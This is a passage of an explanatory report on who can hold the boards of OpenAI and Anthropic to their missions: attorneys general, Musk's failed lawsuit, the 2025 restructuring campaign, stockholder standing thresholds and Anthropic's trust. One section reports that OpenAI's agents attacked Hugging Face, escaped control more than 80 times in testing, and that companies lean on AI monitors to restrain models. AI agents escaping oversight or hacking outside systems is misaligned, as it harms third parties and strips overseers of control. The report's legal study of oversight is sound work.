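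Robinson had been at the company for three and a half years and knew its safety evidence unusually well. A board that wanted an independent view of management could have learned a lot by talking with him privately every few months. It isn't public whether any director had such a talk with him or spoke to him when he left.

His main complaint, however, was about iterative deployment, which OpenAI practices openly. The company releases models, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's directors could learn about the method without a hotline or an auditor, but they needed someone to tell them how large the next failure might be, and then they had to decide whether to accept it.

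## Who can act from outside when a board does not?

If OpenAI's directors never ask how large the next failure might be, very few outsiders can force them to. Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a case, can sue. The state attorney general has standing against a nonprofit's board, and hardly anyone else does. At a public benefit corporation, stockholders can sue if they own enough shares. A member of the public who thinks a board has neglected its mission can write to an attorney general but usually can't sue.

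### What an attorney general can do

Two attorneys general supervise the OpenAI Foundation: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California. Bonta relies on a state law that covers out-of-state nonprofits if they do business or hold assets in California. The Foundation's 2025 agreement with him identifies it as one of these nonprofits.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can demand documents and sue directors who misuse a charity's assets or neglect its purpose. They can also object to a major transaction, which is how they got commitments from OpenAI.

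Removing a director is harder. California law lets the attorney general ask a court to remove a nonprofit's director for dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of duty, and the court can bar that person from returning for a time. But legislators wrote this rule for California nonprofits, so it may not apply to one incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code lets the Court of Chancery remove a director after a felony conviction or a judgment for disloyalty, but only at the request of the corporation or its stockholders. Jennings would probably have to rely on the court's general power over charities.

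Neither attorney general can dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He works for OpenAI Group, which is not a charity, so to force his removal they would have to show that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty by keeping him.

Attorneys general rarely try to remove a nonprofit's leaders. Many of their charity offices are small, and judges defer to directors who make honest, informed decisions. In the best-known recent attempt, New York's attorney general sued the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group, and its longtime leader Wayne LaPierre in August 2020. LaPierre announced his resignation in January 2024, just before the trial. A jury found that he had misspent the group's money, and that July a judge barred him from paid positions there for ten years.

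The case took almost four years, even though much of the evidence was about private flights and luxury travel, which jurors can easily understand. When directors are too trusting about safety tests, there are no similar expense records to use as evidence.

An attorney general may also hesitate to sue a large employer that the state wants to keep. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions he had won, along with protection for charitable assets and priority for safety. He nevertheless sued OpenAI about a year later.

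### Musk tries to enforce the mission himself

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He later accused Altman and Greg Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the nonprofit's founding mission, and of unjustly enriching themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

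Donors usually can't sue over how a charity uses their gifts, because the money is no longer theirs. Courts sometimes make an exception for a donor who gave on specific terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's charitable trust claim go to trial in federal court in Oakland, so she evidently didn't think he lacked standing. That is mildly encouraging for other donors, but few could afford a case like this.

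Musk's suit also named Bonta. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta argued that the federal court had no jurisdiction over him and that Musk had no valid claim against him. An attorney general can generally decide whether to enforce a charity's purpose, and a donor who disagrees can do little about it.

The trial lasted three weeks and ended on May 18, 2026. After less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because Musk's version of events put his claims within the limit, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*. The jury's finding was only advisory, but she accepted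 it the same day. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

The jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, although William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, said they had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". They didn't rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they also didn't reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. The judge never had to decide on a remedy, so the case doesn't show whether a court would remove Altman as chief executive or director at a donor's request.

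A three-year limit on filing suit makes it hard to challenge a board that has gradually stopped doing its job. Each small concession to management may look harmless, and by the time the pattern is clear, the earliest concessions may be too old to sue over. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring many cases over charitable assets, so Bonta could take up some complaints that Musk raised too late.

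### The campaign of 2025

OpenAI's critics had more success with the attorneys general than Musk had in court. After OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control, the Not For Private Gain campaign published an open letter to Bonta and Jennings in April 2025. The campaign's leaders included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. A separate coalition of nonprofits, EyesOnOpenAI, pressed Bonta to protect the charity's assets.

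On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The campaigners thought the new plan was still too vague and sent a second letter a week later. In a letter to Bonta's office that month, OpenAI (2025) responded to a petition against the restructuring, writing that many of its legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The table compares OpenAI's original plan with the result in October 2025, using Not For Private Gain's analysis.

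| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's control of the company | Only the votes of a minority shareholder | Appoints the directors and can stop releases |
| Mission ahead of profit | Not required | Required on safety and security |
| Attorneys general's oversight of the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's powers and the new agreements |
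| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly worth 9–19% of the company | 26% |
| The nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence | Not mentioned | No special right |
| Cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | Removed |

The first four rows improved on the original plan, some by a lot. The last two were losses for the campaigners, because OpenAI had previously promised that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence and receive any profits above the cap. The campaigners also wanted the mission to come first in other decisions where it might conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

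It is harder to show how much of this the campaign caused. Jennings had opened her review on October 9, 2024, six months before the open letter, and had hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the plan. Bonta had been investigating for about as long or longer. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general and doesn't mention the campaigners. OpenAI gave public pressure some of the credit, saying in May 2025 that it had decided on the change after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general.

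The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they could have gone to court to block the restructuring, which the campaigners almost certainly couldn't have done. But the campaign gave them detailed legal arguments and made it harder for them to accept a weak deal. Without it, the attorneys general might have settled for a fair price for the charity's assets and not addressed who would control the company. Nobody outside the negotiations can say which concessions the company would have made without the campaign.

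### How the attorneys general could enforce the agreements

If OpenAI breaks its agreement with California, Attorney General Rob Bonta can take it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, whose authority both sides have accepted. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. When the Foundation gives notice of a major change, such as a sale of control, Bonta can hire experts to review it at the Foundation's expense. But the agreement sets no penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a missed deadline or a board that lacked independence.

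Both attorneys general can also enforce directors' general duty to the mission. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors kept company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. They could therefore challenge a board for failing to act, which is mostly how a captured board fails. This power would be hard to use because the state would need to know what the committee had seen and why it decided as it did. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require written reasons at the time of each important decision.

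The agreement also shows how closely the nonprofit and the business are tied. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, an operating company within the business, signed it on the nonprofit's behalf, even though the agreement was meant to protect the nonprofit's control of the business. Corporate groups often share lawyers, and the signature doesn't prove that anyone neglected the nonprofit's interests.

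Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that OpenAI had not omitted any facts material to his review. Campaigners have since questioned whether OpenAI met that condition. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, evidence from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the agreement. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office.

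To use the condition, Bonta would have to show that the deal was far enough along in October 2025 that OpenAI should have disclosed it, and that the deal would have mattered to his review. He would then face investors who had since put $122 billion into the restructured company. A judge would probably be more willing to order stricter conflict-of-interest rules than to undo the restructuring. The three men's shares don't prove impropriety, since directors without a stake may have approved the contract. But the episode shows that a failed lawsuit can help an attorney general by making public information that a company might not disclose voluntarily.

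### What they have done since

The attorneys general of California and Delaware both began investigating OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In California, Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Baker reported on November 2 that Jennings's department in Delaware had also served a subpoena (*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Two weeks later, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

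The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, misleading the public about its precautions, and breaking its internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations.

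METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on instructions to restrain them (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If California wins its lawsuit against OpenAI, other developers may therefore also have to change their methods.

Bonta's lawyers also accuse OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. They say it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. If that is right, even a state with subpoena power has struggled to get a full account from management. The Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops models, so its members shouldn't need a subpoena and could ask for the list of all 80 incidents themselves.

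The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its charity law. The cited laws let the state treat OpenAI like any other business that endangers the public. The state is asking for penalties and for court orders that could change how OpenAI tests models, whatever the board thinks. Such orders wouldn't by themselves replace any director or make the board more independent of Altman. But naming the Foundation as a defendant gives its directors a strong reason to find out what happened. It may also push them closer to management, because the directors and management now have a case to defend together.

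Other officials have acted too, mostly under laws that have nothing to do with charities:

- The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under consumer protection law, over harms attributed to ChatGPT, and wants to hold Altman personally liable.
- In August, 15 states demanded that OpenAI be more open about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).
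- In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Florida's case puts the most direct pressure on Altman because he could have to pay damages or penalties himself. A board might find it easier to restrain a chief executive who faces that risk. But all of this began after something had gone wrong, and an independent board is supposed to act before that happens.

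### What stockholders can do

Stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue over the balancing duty only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. They can combine their shares to reach the minimum.

OpenAI Group is still unlisted, so the 2% rule applies. At the restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion, so the minimum holding was worth:

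$130 billion × 2 ÷ 26 = $10 billion

The company's value has risen since, so the minimum stake needed to sue is higher now. The Foundation and Microsoft own enough, but few other shareholders could reach it without joining together. If the Foundation sued, its directors would mostly be suing themselves. A stock listing would cut the minimum to $2 million, which would let far more people sue the board for neglecting the public, though it may also put more pressure on the board to please investors.

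Anthropic is already listed. At the offering price of $83, the minimum there is:

$2 million ÷ $83 = about 24,100 shares

A former employee who had kept that many shares, or a charity to which a founder had given them, could challenge the board over a reckless release. Either might care more about the company's purpose than a pension fund would. Most investors with enough shares have little reason to pay for a lawsuit that could make those shares less valuable. OpenAI's investors considered suing its board in November 2023 because it had dismissed Altman, which was the most independent thing the board had done.

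No stockholder is known to have won a case of this kind in Delaware. The first ruling on these directors' duties, in July 2026, dismissed the case. A director who is informed and has no personal interest in a decision satisfies the balancing duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it. Proving that about a release is much harder than convincing a judge that the release was unwise. Stockholders may do better with a claim that directors ignored clear warnings, as in the Blue Bell case, or had a conflict of interest. The $2 million minimum doesn't apply to those claims.

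### Who could compel Anthropic's trustees?

Stockholders can sue Anthropic's directors, but they can't make the Long-Term Benefit Trust choose better ones. The trustees have a duty to the trust's purpose, but nobody elected them and they have no outside beneficiaries who could sue them. Their main job is to elect directors, and a trustee can fail at it by doing too little.

An attorney general probably could not step in at Anthropic as Bonta and Jennings can at the OpenAI Foundation, because Anthropic is a business and its trust is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim but is not a charity. State and federal officials can still sue Anthropic if its models harm people or it misleads customers. Such a suit could make the company pay or change its testing, but it would not oblige the trustees to replace a director who had become too close to Dario Amodei.

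The 2023 trust agreement let two kinds of outsider enforce it: Anthropic itself, and groups of stockholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. This could be useful if trustees took bribes or used the trust for a private cause, but Anthropic and its stockholders are largely the people the trust was meant to restrain. Amazon and Google, the largest outside stockholders, also sell Anthropic computing power, so they would gain little from a trust that slowed the company down. Researchers, customers and members of the public had no comparable right.

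If the trustees had left Jay Kreps's board seat empty for two years after he resigned in May 2026, the trust would have lost its majority through their inaction. Anthropic could have sued to make them fill it, but its board would normally have had to approve the lawsuit. With three directors from the trust and three others, neither group could have approved it alone, and Amodei would have had little reason to support it.
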